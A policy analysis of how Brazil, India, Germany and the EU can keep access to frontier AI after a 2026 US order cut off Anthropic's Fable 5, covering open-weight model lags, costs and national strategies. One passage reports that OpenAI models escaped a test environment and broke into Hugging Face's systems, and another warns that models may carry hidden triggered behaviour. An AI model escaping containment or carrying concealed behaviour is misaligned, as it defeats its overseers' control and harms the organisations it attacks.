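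Lutnick's letter was harsher than the Diffusion Rule in that it gave Germany no better terms than China. It also gave foreign companies no warning, while governments under the rule knew their tier, had months to prepare and could negotiate for a larger allowance. But predictable restrictions are not necessarily milder. The rule would have constrained Brazil and India for years, whereas the letter affected access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

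### China's talks on export controls

Chinese models are the obvious alternative to American ones, but Chinese officials have also discussed restricting foreign access to them. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on overseas transfers. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), the talks covered both open and closed models, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China.

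The officials had not yet made a decision or published a regulation. The effect on middle powers would depend on what any controls covered. If they covered only transfers of models abroad, a Chinese company might need permission to install a model in a São Paulo data centre, but a bank there could keep using the model on servers in China. If they also covered remote use, as the American order did, the bank would lose access.

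If China required a licence for new open-weight releases, countries could keep running any Chinese models they had already downloaded, but an official could delay or refuse the release of later ones. A middle power that replaced an American supplier with a Chinese one would therefore still depend on a foreign government's permission for new models.

### How other governments reacted

The European Commission first objected to the different treatment of Americans and foreigners. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the cybersecurity risks "a shared challenge" and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation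 on frontier AI*, 2026). The Commission then took the matter up with the White House, since Anthropic could not restore access on its own authority (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

The British government asked for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and American officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the controls for everyone. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the episode showed why Britain needed more "sovereign AI capability". Britain did not get an exemption even though its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic examine Fable 5's safeguards before release.

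In France, the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. But AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that companies and governments need them to find flaws before attackers do.

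### Were allies the target, and would a cut-off last?

The US government can almost certainly withdraw a model from its closest allies without notice, but it is much less clear that it wanted to deprive them of AI. City AM reports that officials originally meant to force Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the risk, which AI Frontiers also considers plausible. American customers lost access too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers rates as comparable to Fable 5, stayed on sale abroad throughout, and a government trying to keep capable AI from Europeans would probably have restricted that model as well.

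But when officials began to restore access to Mythos 5, they started with American organisations. Allies lost a security tool in a dispute between a company and its own government, and then waited longer than Americans to get it back.

The ban on Fable 5 was short, which is mildly reassuring. AI Frontiers correctly predicted on 19 June that access would return, partly because Anthropic could not easily develop new models without its foreign researchers. But that pressure may not help foreign customers next time. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff but left most of the world locked out, and a future order could include the same exemption from the start.

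Foreign revenue is a more general reason to expect short cut-offs. AI Frontiers argues that restrictions become less likely as American companies have more to lose in Europe, and cites Nvidia, which won permission to sell chips to China because that market was so important to the company. The US government also says it wants American AI to dominate the world, which it cannot achieve if foreign buyers think the supply is unreliable.

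Foreign revenue seems more likely to shorten a cut-off than to prevent one. AI Frontiers gives no figures for the revenue at stake, and the loss falls first on the developer, which does not decide whether to cut off access. Anthropic was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), yet it complied within hours. Anton Leicht told Axios that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

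A developer can also restrict access without a government order, and lifting export controls does not oblige it to give foreign governments the same access as its own. In September, Anthropic declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

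The June order did limited economic damage, in part because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few organisations depended on it yet. AI Frontiers notes that European governments have not yet built leading American models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure. Once they have, a similar order could do far more harm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that internal tools and automated workflows may call a restricted model without any employee choosing it. A hospital might discover that it depends on such a model only when its appointment system stops working. The length of the disruption would then depend on whether another available model could do the same job.

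## How far behind the newest models can a country afford to be?

For most countries, the best substitute for a closed American model is an open-weight model released some months later. If that model can do nearly everything hospitals, banks and ministries need from AI, losing access to the newest one is a nuisance, and a government can concentrate on putting AI to use. But a government needs guaranteed access to the frontier, or a model of its own, if a few months' lag is enough to lose a market or a war. Much of the disagreement about what middle powers should do is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

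### Carnegie's four scenarios

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) and two Carnegie colleagues argue that a country's best strategy depends on two things it does not control. One is how fast the frontier advances. The other is the frontier premium, meaning the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Together these give four scenarios:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
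|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies build AI that others cannot easily copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the ability and a reason to ration the best models, even among allies. Winter-Levy and colleagues think some middle powers would do best in this world by holding a position in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

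The names of the other three scenarios suggest where they belong in the table, and the two variables suggest a strategy for each. In Adopt for Advantage, every country can get similar tools and has time to learn them, so the gains go to whoever uses them best. In Transform or Die, very capable AI reaches everyone almost at once, and a country has to reorganise its companies and public services quickly or lose business to countries that do. In Tiered Access, the best models are much better than the rest but improve slowly, which gives a government time to bargain for access to them.

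The two variables are linked, because very large computing clusters could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world could also move from one scenario to another, so the Carnegie team recommends policies that help in several scenarios, above all finding leverage in the supply chain.

### How large is the lag?

Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The method is fairly lenient, because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once it is plausibly as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

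*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a more recent comparison, finds a shorter lag for the best Chinese model, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. By 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a country that had lost Fable 5 in the June shutdown could have downloaded a model that scored higher on this index.

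The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmark is public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. The longer figure is probably more relevant to a government, because developers have not tuned their models to government data such as the Brazilian tax authority's case files.

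The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), shows that a model's abilities can be uneven. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But it completed the simulated attack on a company network far less often than the strongest closed models did. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. The hacking results are preliminary, and the overall estimate for Kimi K3 rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

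The frontier premium is about how much more useful the newer model is, and none of these figures measures that directly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 when it appeared in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because both can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic most of its revenue.

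*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. If progress were twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about three. The same lag in months can thus be tolerable when progress is slow but a serious disadvantage when it is fast.

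A model's ability to complete longer tasks only helps people who have long tasks to give it. Mozilla finds that either kind of model is adequate for work that takes less than eight hours.

### Why the lag could shrink or grow

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. If frontier training costs also grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, a model as good as last year's best costs about a seventh as much to train as this year's best. With a six-month lag, the cost is about two-fifths that of this year's best, and with a two-year lag it is about a fiftieth.

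These rough figures cover only the final training run and assume that the follower knows the improved methods. The follower's costs would also still grow by a factor of 2.4 each year if it wanted to stay the same distance behind. But the figures show why a follower can get by on a much smaller budget than a leader, and why some analysts want middle powers to build a follower together.

Distillation, training a model on another model's answers, can shorten the lag further. It works best where the stronger model rarely refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This is only a hypothesis, but it is plausible because closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer useful answers to train on.

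This shortcut would work less well if developers kept their best models for a small group of approved customers, because followers would have few answers to copy. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay that argues for national models, reports that Anthropic has already tightened its checks on educational accounts, research organisations and start-ups to prevent distillation. The essay adds that leading companies learn from how millions of customers use their products, and can pay for exclusive rights to good training exercises.

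AI-assisted research could widen the gap more abruptly. A developer can use its newest model to design experiments and write code for the next one, months before outsiders get access to it. Suppose this doubled the leaders' pace while followers four months behind continued at the old pace. After a year the followers would be eight months behind, and the gap in capability would be four times as large as at the start. Followers with good models of their own would speed up too, so this is close to a worst case.

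The lag between open-weight models and the frontier shows no clear trend so far. Epoch AI put the average at three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025, and at four months in early 2026. In cybersecurity, however, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warned that open models might not match Claude Mythos Preview's large jump in April. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the US government's testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

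### Is using AI more important than building it?

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should stop trying to win a race they were never going to win. These countries can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and industries, because they have working economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary of the paper warns against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives".

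Suppose a tax office needs 18 months to choose a model, connect it to its records and retrain its staff. If it starts with an open-weight model four months behind the newest, its technology will be 22 months old by the time the system is ready, instead of 18. Halving the time it takes to introduce the system would save nine months, more than twice the four months gained by starting with the newest model.

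But Leicht and Ball do not suggest that old models are good enough. Their first open question is what arrangements could durably guarantee access to imported frontier AI. The June shutdown, four months after they wrote, made that question much harder to answer. In an interview summarised by Reed, Leicht has since argued that allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

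Forethought, a research group, sees adoption itself as a source of security, because the more a country uses a company's models, the more the company would lose by cutting it off. This is true, but the country would also lose more, and in June the US government made that decision, not the company.

*Against Comparative Advantage* accepts that adoption matters and that most uses do not need the newest model, but argues that middle powers need frontier access where small leads compound. For example, one software company might get each new model four months before its rival. If the only advantage is cheaper work, the rival catches up when it gets the model. But if customers who switch during those four months never come back, the first company gains market share with every release, and its rival may go out of business after a few years.

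The essay's author joined the British government to work on a taskforce that decided against funding a "BritGPT", and now worries that such decisions resemble the World Bank's mistake in 1969, when it advised South Korea against building a steel industry. By 1981 the Bank was calling the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. The example is a fair warning against confident forecasts, but a weak guide to the cost of catching up in AI, because a steelworks stays useful for decades while a model that matches today's frontier is out of date within a year. The essay also doesn't estimate how many industries work like the software example, although its case for economic urgency depends heavily on that number.

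The security argument for keeping up is stronger. In an earlier essay, *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht thought countries could survive falling behind while AI remained mainly civilian, but might need near-frontier models to resist AI-powered aggression. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much defensive work, such as sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the best model. They still call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity".

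AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as preparation time, because defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A country without access to those closed models has no such head start, since its defenders and its attackers can download the same open model on the same day.

A tax office could probably manage with a model that is a year old. A software exporter might lose customers if its model were even a few months old. Almost any lag is a risk for a national cybersecurity agency, so guaranteed access is worth the most there.

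### What most states can control

Woodward and Rogoyski list four kinds of control that they think states without frontier developers can achieve. Their costs are orders of magnitude, not budgets:

| Control | What it involves | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Running open-weight or licensed models on infrastructure under national control, for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
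| Data and audit powers | National authority over the data that AI systems use, and a legal right to inspect those systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
| Adapted national models | Further training of open-weight models for local languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing capacity | Independent tests of what models can do, and training for the people who run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

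Domestic inference is the only one of these that keeps a service running after a foreign supplier withdraws. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that rate, $100 million would buy roughly 2,000 to 3,300 chips with their supporting equipment. A copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 might need about 30 chips, so the country could run about 70 to 110 copies, each serving many people at once. That is probably enough for sensitive government work and essential hospital systems, but far too little for a whole economy.

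Capacity may also become harder to buy, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for inference seems to be growing much faster than supply. Smaller models reduce the problem. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year, so a local council that can accept that lag may not need a data centre.

Audit powers do little once a country has been cut off from a model, but they can show its government beforehand where it depends on that model. An adapted national model can serve a language that large developers neglect, but it inherits the abilities and faults of the model it is built on, and every month spent adapting it adds to its lag behind the newest models. Testing capacity helps with all of this, because a government that cannot test models on its own work has to rely on public benchmarks,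 which may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### Open weights as a hedge

A downloaded model protects a country against a cut-off, and it can also keep sensitive data within the country's borders and cost much less to run. At list prices, one of AISI's long test runs cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model did not get as far.

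An older open model has already worked as a hedge at least once. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's most capable models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an older open model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

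The main weakness of open-weight models is their safeguards. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair its filters. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for downloaded copies, and users can often undo the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A health ministry can put filters around its own copy, so the danger comes mostly from other people's copies. If Brazil refused to use a powerful open-weight model, criminals could still download it and use it to attack Brazilian hospitals. Each country therefore has good reason to use such models once they exist, but all of them might be safer if developers withheld the most dangerous ones.

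Running a model domestically does not make it trustworthy either. *Against Comparative Advantage* warns that a developer could give a model hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and that researchers have no reliable way to rule this out. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with a full account of its training data. The risk matters most in defence and intelligence, where a middle power is also most likely to need a strong fallback.

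Future models might not be open. Training costs billions of dollars, and that money is harder to earn back if a company gives away its best model. Alibaba kept the weights of two recent Qwen models closed. Meta did the same with Muse Spark, partly because the model had triggered internal safety thresholds. The Chinese government has discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models. In July 2026 the US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, though Mozilla reports that the government decided against a ban. Expert opinion could also shift. After a wave of serious software flaws in October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

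Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December gave countries a choice of capable open-weight models from both the United States and China. Both supplies are less likely to stop at once than one alone, although a serious AI-enabled attack could lead both governments to restrict them.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store weights they have lawfully obtained, and to maintain the capacity to run them, instead of counting on future downloads. Countries would also need to test the stored model on real work in advance, since a hospital booking system built around one model may fail with another. If open releases stopped in December 2026 and closed models continued to improve, a stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about fifteen months behind them by December 2027. It would still process tax returns as well as before, but it would be much less useful against attackers with newer models.

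## What strategies have Brazil, India, Germany and the EU adopted?

Governments have to spend money on AI before they know how fast the frontier will move or how reliable foreign supply will be. Chatham House sorts what a middle power can do into four options:

| Option | What the country does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Concentrates money on one part of the AI supply chain until others depend on it | The Netherlands, through ASML | The niche loses its value, or a foreign company buys the business, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014 |
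| Align | Commits to American or Chinese technology in return for guaranteed access | The United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre project | The superpower's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money, rules and purchasing with other countries | The EU | Members disagree, and the pooled effort still falls short of a superpower's |
| Hedge | Buys from several foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where independence matters most | Japan and Singapore | High costs, and suspicion from every supplier's government |

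Hedging requires engineers who can make American cloud services, Chinese hardware and domestic models work together. It also requires purchasing rules that prevent any one supplier from locking the government in. Sharing works best among countries that face the same threat and trust one another.

Chatham House does not classify Brazil, India or Germany. Judging by what they have funded, Brazil and India mostly hedge, while Germany shares through the EU and tries to specialise in AI for industry. But all four buy their most advanced AI chips from American companies, so each is closely aligned with the United States on hardware, whatever its strategy on models.

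### Brazil

In July 2024 the Brazilian government presented a national AI plan worth R$23 billion over five years, or about $4 billion at the time. Its aims include language models trained on Brazilian data in Portuguese and a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world. The largest item, about R$13.8 billion, supports innovation in companies, mostly through loans. Companies have to apply for these loans and repay them, so the state itself will spend less than the plan's total. About R$5.8 billion is for AI infrastructure and development, including the supercomputer.

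A top-five supercomputer would help Brazilian scientists a great deal, but it would not bring Brazil close to the AI frontier. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its members jointly buy supercomputers, reports in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) that Germany's JUPITER ranks among the world's ten most powerful systems. JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips, a quarter of the number the EU now requires in its largest planned data centres. The usual supercomputer ranking also measures scientific calculation and leaves out most of the private clusters that train frontier models.

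Brazilian companies have kept costs down by adapting foreign models. Maritaca AI, a company in Campinas, made its first Sabiá models by training Meta's LLaMA and other open models further on Portuguese text. This is a sensible way to serve Brazilian users, but the next Brazilian model may depend on whether a foreign developer keeps publishing its weights.

Brazil's data-centre policy is closer to specialising. Most of the country's electricity comes from renewable sources, and the government wants to attract companies that need clean power for AI. In September 2025 President Lula introduced Redata, which suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment for operators that used clean energy, invested in Brazilian research and offered at least 10 per cent of their capacity to the domestic market. He did this through a provisional measure, which expired in February 2026 because Congress had not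 approved it. The government then had to seek the same tax breaks through an ordinary bill.

Under the 10 per cent rule, an operator with 100 megawatts of capacity would have had to offer 10 to Brazilian customers and could have used the other 90 to serve customers abroad. Brazil would gain construction work and electricity sales, but would not control the models running in the data centre. In December 2025 TikTok, whose parent company is the Chinese firm ByteDance, announced a data centre in the state of Ceará with investment of more than R$200 billion, almost nine times the budget of the national AI plan.

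Belli, who works at a law school in Rio de Janeiro, says that companies selling "sovereign AI" tend to define it as control over infrastructure and local storage of data. The Ceará data centre could meet that definition. Belli's own test is whether Brazilians can understand, develop and regulate the systems they use, and the data centre would do little to help them do that.

Brazil buys technology from both the United States and China. Serpro, the federal data-processing company, runs a government cloud in its own buildings with technology from suppliers including Amazon and Huawei. In January 2026 Brazil and the EU recognised each other's data-protection rules as adequate, which lets companies move personal data between them without extra safeguards. Having several partners gives Brazil alternatives but did not prevent American pressure. In July 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of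 50 per cent on many Brazilian goods, and US trade officials opened an investigation that covered digital trade and Pix, Brazil's public instant-payment system.

### India

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (then about $1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission. That is less than a dollar per Indian, compared with about $20 per Brazilian in Brazil's plan. The national budget for 2026–27 gave the mission ₹1,000 crore, about a tenth of the five-year total.

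Most of the mission's effect so far has come from subsidizing chip access. The government pays part of the cost when Indian developers rent compute from approved private providers. By July 2026 it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to the technology minister's statement to parliament, reported in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That equals about 1,060 chips running for a year, or four or five chips per project. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second continuously, all the approved hours would yield about a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that mark a frontier model.

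These amounts are enough for smaller models and for research. The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 large and eight small. Sarvam AI has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Gnani.AI is working on a model with spoken input and output, and BharatGen on models for many Indian languages. On 26 November 2026 the government launched another family, Chariot-1 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Sarvam's larger model has about one twenty-seventh as many parameters as Kimi K3. Parameter counts are a crude measure, but these models are clearly not attempts to match the frontier. They make more sense as a way to serve people whose languages matter little to American developers.

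There is less evidence about use. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions. It also cites India's third-place world ranking in a Stanford index of AI "vibrancy", but the index covers a country's AI activity broadly and does not test its models.

India's best asset for AI adoption may be its digital public infrastructure, shared systems that the state sponsors and private companies build on. More than a billion people have an Aadhaar identity number, and UPI lets people send money instantly between accounts at different banks. A company that offers farmers a voice assistant for crop insurance does not have to build its own identity checks or payment system. If it loses access to a foreign model, it can replace the model and keep using the same identity and payment systems. This should make a cut-off less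 disruptive, though it doesn't remove the dependence on foreign AI.

India still relies on foreign chips. Fourteen companies won contracts to supply them, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists the makers as Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, all of them American. As the title suggests, the suppliers may also rent capacity to foreign customers, which would make those chips unavailable to Indian developers while they are in use.

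The Indian government also plans to take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports. At the $1.5 billion valuation in Sarvam's funding round, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million and would give taxpayers a share of any success but little control over the company.

India's government may also ask the defence and aerospace sectors to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). This would prevent foreign suppliers from cutting off access or seeing the data. But weaker models could do the most harm in defence, and the models India has built so far are far smaller than the best open-weight ones. For some of this work, running a strong foreign open-weight model on Indian machines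 might be a better compromise, although hidden behaviour in the model would remain a concern.

India hedges between the United States and China in its diplomacy. It works with the United States on semiconductors and defence technology, and belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia. It also chairs BRICS in 2026, whose members include China, Russia and Brazil. But after a deadly border clash with China in 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. It therefore has fewer alternatives to American technology than its diplomacy suggests, unless it is willing to rely on downloaded Chinese models.

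### Germany

The German government's high-tech agenda of July 2025 set a target for AI to generate 10 per cent of economic output by 2030. Germany's main advantage is its manufacturing. Car makers, chemical companies and machine builders hold detailed records of how their equipment behaves and fails, which American developers cannot collect from the web.

Brookings regards industrial AI as the most realistic opportunity for middle powers, because American companies are less established in factories than in offices. Competing manufacturers could improve a shared model without handing over their data. Each plant would train a copy on its own records and send back only the changes to the weights.

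China is the harder competitor here, accounting for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to avoid competing on price and to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems whose owners care about who controls the technology. This advice seems right, but such systems offer a narrower opportunity than Germany's 10 per cent target implies. A German manufacturer of packaging machines would still have to compete with cheaper Chinese machines that also use AI.

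For compute, Germany has the JUPITER supercomputer and an "industrial AI cloud" in Munich, which Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia opened in early 2026 with about 10,000 Nvidia chips. Both are in Germany and use American chips.

Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known developer of AI models, once looked like a German rival to OpenAI, but it stopped building large general models and turned to specialised tools for businesses. In April 2026 the Heidelberg company agreed to join Canada's Cohere. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, promised €500 million towards Cohere's next funding round. The companies plan to offer their models on STACKIT, Schwarz's cloud service, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026).

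The new company would be mostly under Canadian control, although Schwarz Digits describes it as "anchored in Germany and Canada". Hemmadi (2026) reports that it would keep Cohere's name, have its headquarters in Canada and remain Canadian-owned, and that both governments support the deal. Cohere's shareholders would get about 90 per cent of the shares and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, according to a Handelsblatt report cited by Infinity Compliance.

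For Germany this is a form of sharing. Germany gains a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing controls, and German customers can run the service in German data centres. But Germany also gives up most of its say over a company it had hoped would make it independent. On 29 October 2026 Cohere announced a first close of the funding round, led by Schwarz, with new investors including the Canadian government and returning ones including Nvidia. The target is up to C$7 billion, according to Sacra, which tracks private companies and notes that Cohere did not disclose how much it had raised. Even the full amount would be around one per cent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026.

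The German government is still trying to build new developers. SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a Europe-wide contest for up to ten teams, with up to €25 million for each and cuts after every stage. After two years, up to three teams would remain. In *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, SPRIND promises to back each of them "to raise up to €1B". The agency itself would therefore contribute at most €250 million, and most of the later billions would have to come from investors. One advantage of the design is that teams can try unusual methods instead of copying the leaders with less money, but it won't produce finalists until 2028.

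Germany also works closely with France. In November 2025 the two governments backed a partnership between the German software company SAP and France's Mistral to develop AI for public administration. Germany relies on the EU for scale and has supported joint purchasing of compute, but it has also pressed for lighter EU rules on industrial AI to protect its manufacturers.

### The European Union

The EU has the largest programme of the four. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a package on "technology sovereignty", which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said was about "making our own choices" (The National, 2026). The biggest investment is in AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running advanced models.

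In February 2025 the Commission launched InvestAI, an effort to mobilise €200 billion, of which €20 billion was for gigafactories. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, describes how the Commission then reduced its share. Under the tender that opened on 30 July 2026, the EU would provide about €5 billion, member states another €5 billion and private investors about €20 billion. The tender has two parts, called lots, and two phases. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reproduces the Commission's funding terms, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the number of chips:

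| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money for each, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money for each, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum AI chips at each finished site | 75,000 | 100,000 |

The first phase would cost the EU up to €1 billion and the second up to €4 billion. Only the first billion is available under the current budget. The rest depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Member states are still negotiating that budget, and if they cut it, the EU could end up with several half-built gigafactories.

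If the EU completes all seven, they will contain at least 600,000 chips. The €30 billion budget works out at €50,000 per chip, including buildings and power equipment. That is somewhat above the $30,000 to $50,000 implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a large cluster, so the budget is plausible at current prices. Private operators would have to cover the running costs by selling compute.

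One finished gigafactory with 100,000 chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at more realistic efficiency. JUPITER, with about a quarter as many chips, would need about four times as long. But the EU and its members would be buying computing time, not a whole gigafactory. A text from the Council of the EU caps the EU's purchase at 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and with matching national money the public share would be about a third. A public project that needed a whole site for a month would have to rent the rest from the operator.

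Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, so that governments can finish their budget procedures. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expected to select the sites in early 2027 and have them start operating within 18 months, which means mid-2028 at best.

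The EU is also paying for a model. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) calls this a scale "associated with the world's most advanced AI systems", but South Korea's A.X K1 already has 519 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has seven times the EU's minimum. Even if EUROPA's model isn't a frontier model, it could be very useful to a Maltese or Estonian ministry because it will work in their languages.

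The more ambitious project is the Frontier AI Initiative. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes it as a joint project of France, Germany and the Commission, which were to launch it in the first quarter of 2026 as the best-funded non-profit AI effort in the world. An expert forum first met in April. Its members warned that models behind the frontier are an imperfect substitute for those at it and that the next one to two years could be decisive, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). If they are right, the first gigafactories will open as that period ends. In July the Commission's AI Office was still prioritizing the experts' recommendations.

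Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, accuses the European Commission of assembling its headline AI funding figures from money it had already committed. Most of the €1 billion announced for its strategy to promote the use of AI, for example, came from existing research and digital programmes.

Brookings points to the about €2 trillion a year that public authorities in the EU spend on goods, services and construction, 200 times the public money for the gigafactories. If they committed even a small part of this to European AI services in advance, suppliers could borrow against the contracts, much as early airline orders helped to finance Airbus. This would use money that governments already spend, but hospitals and ministries could end up paying more for worse tools.

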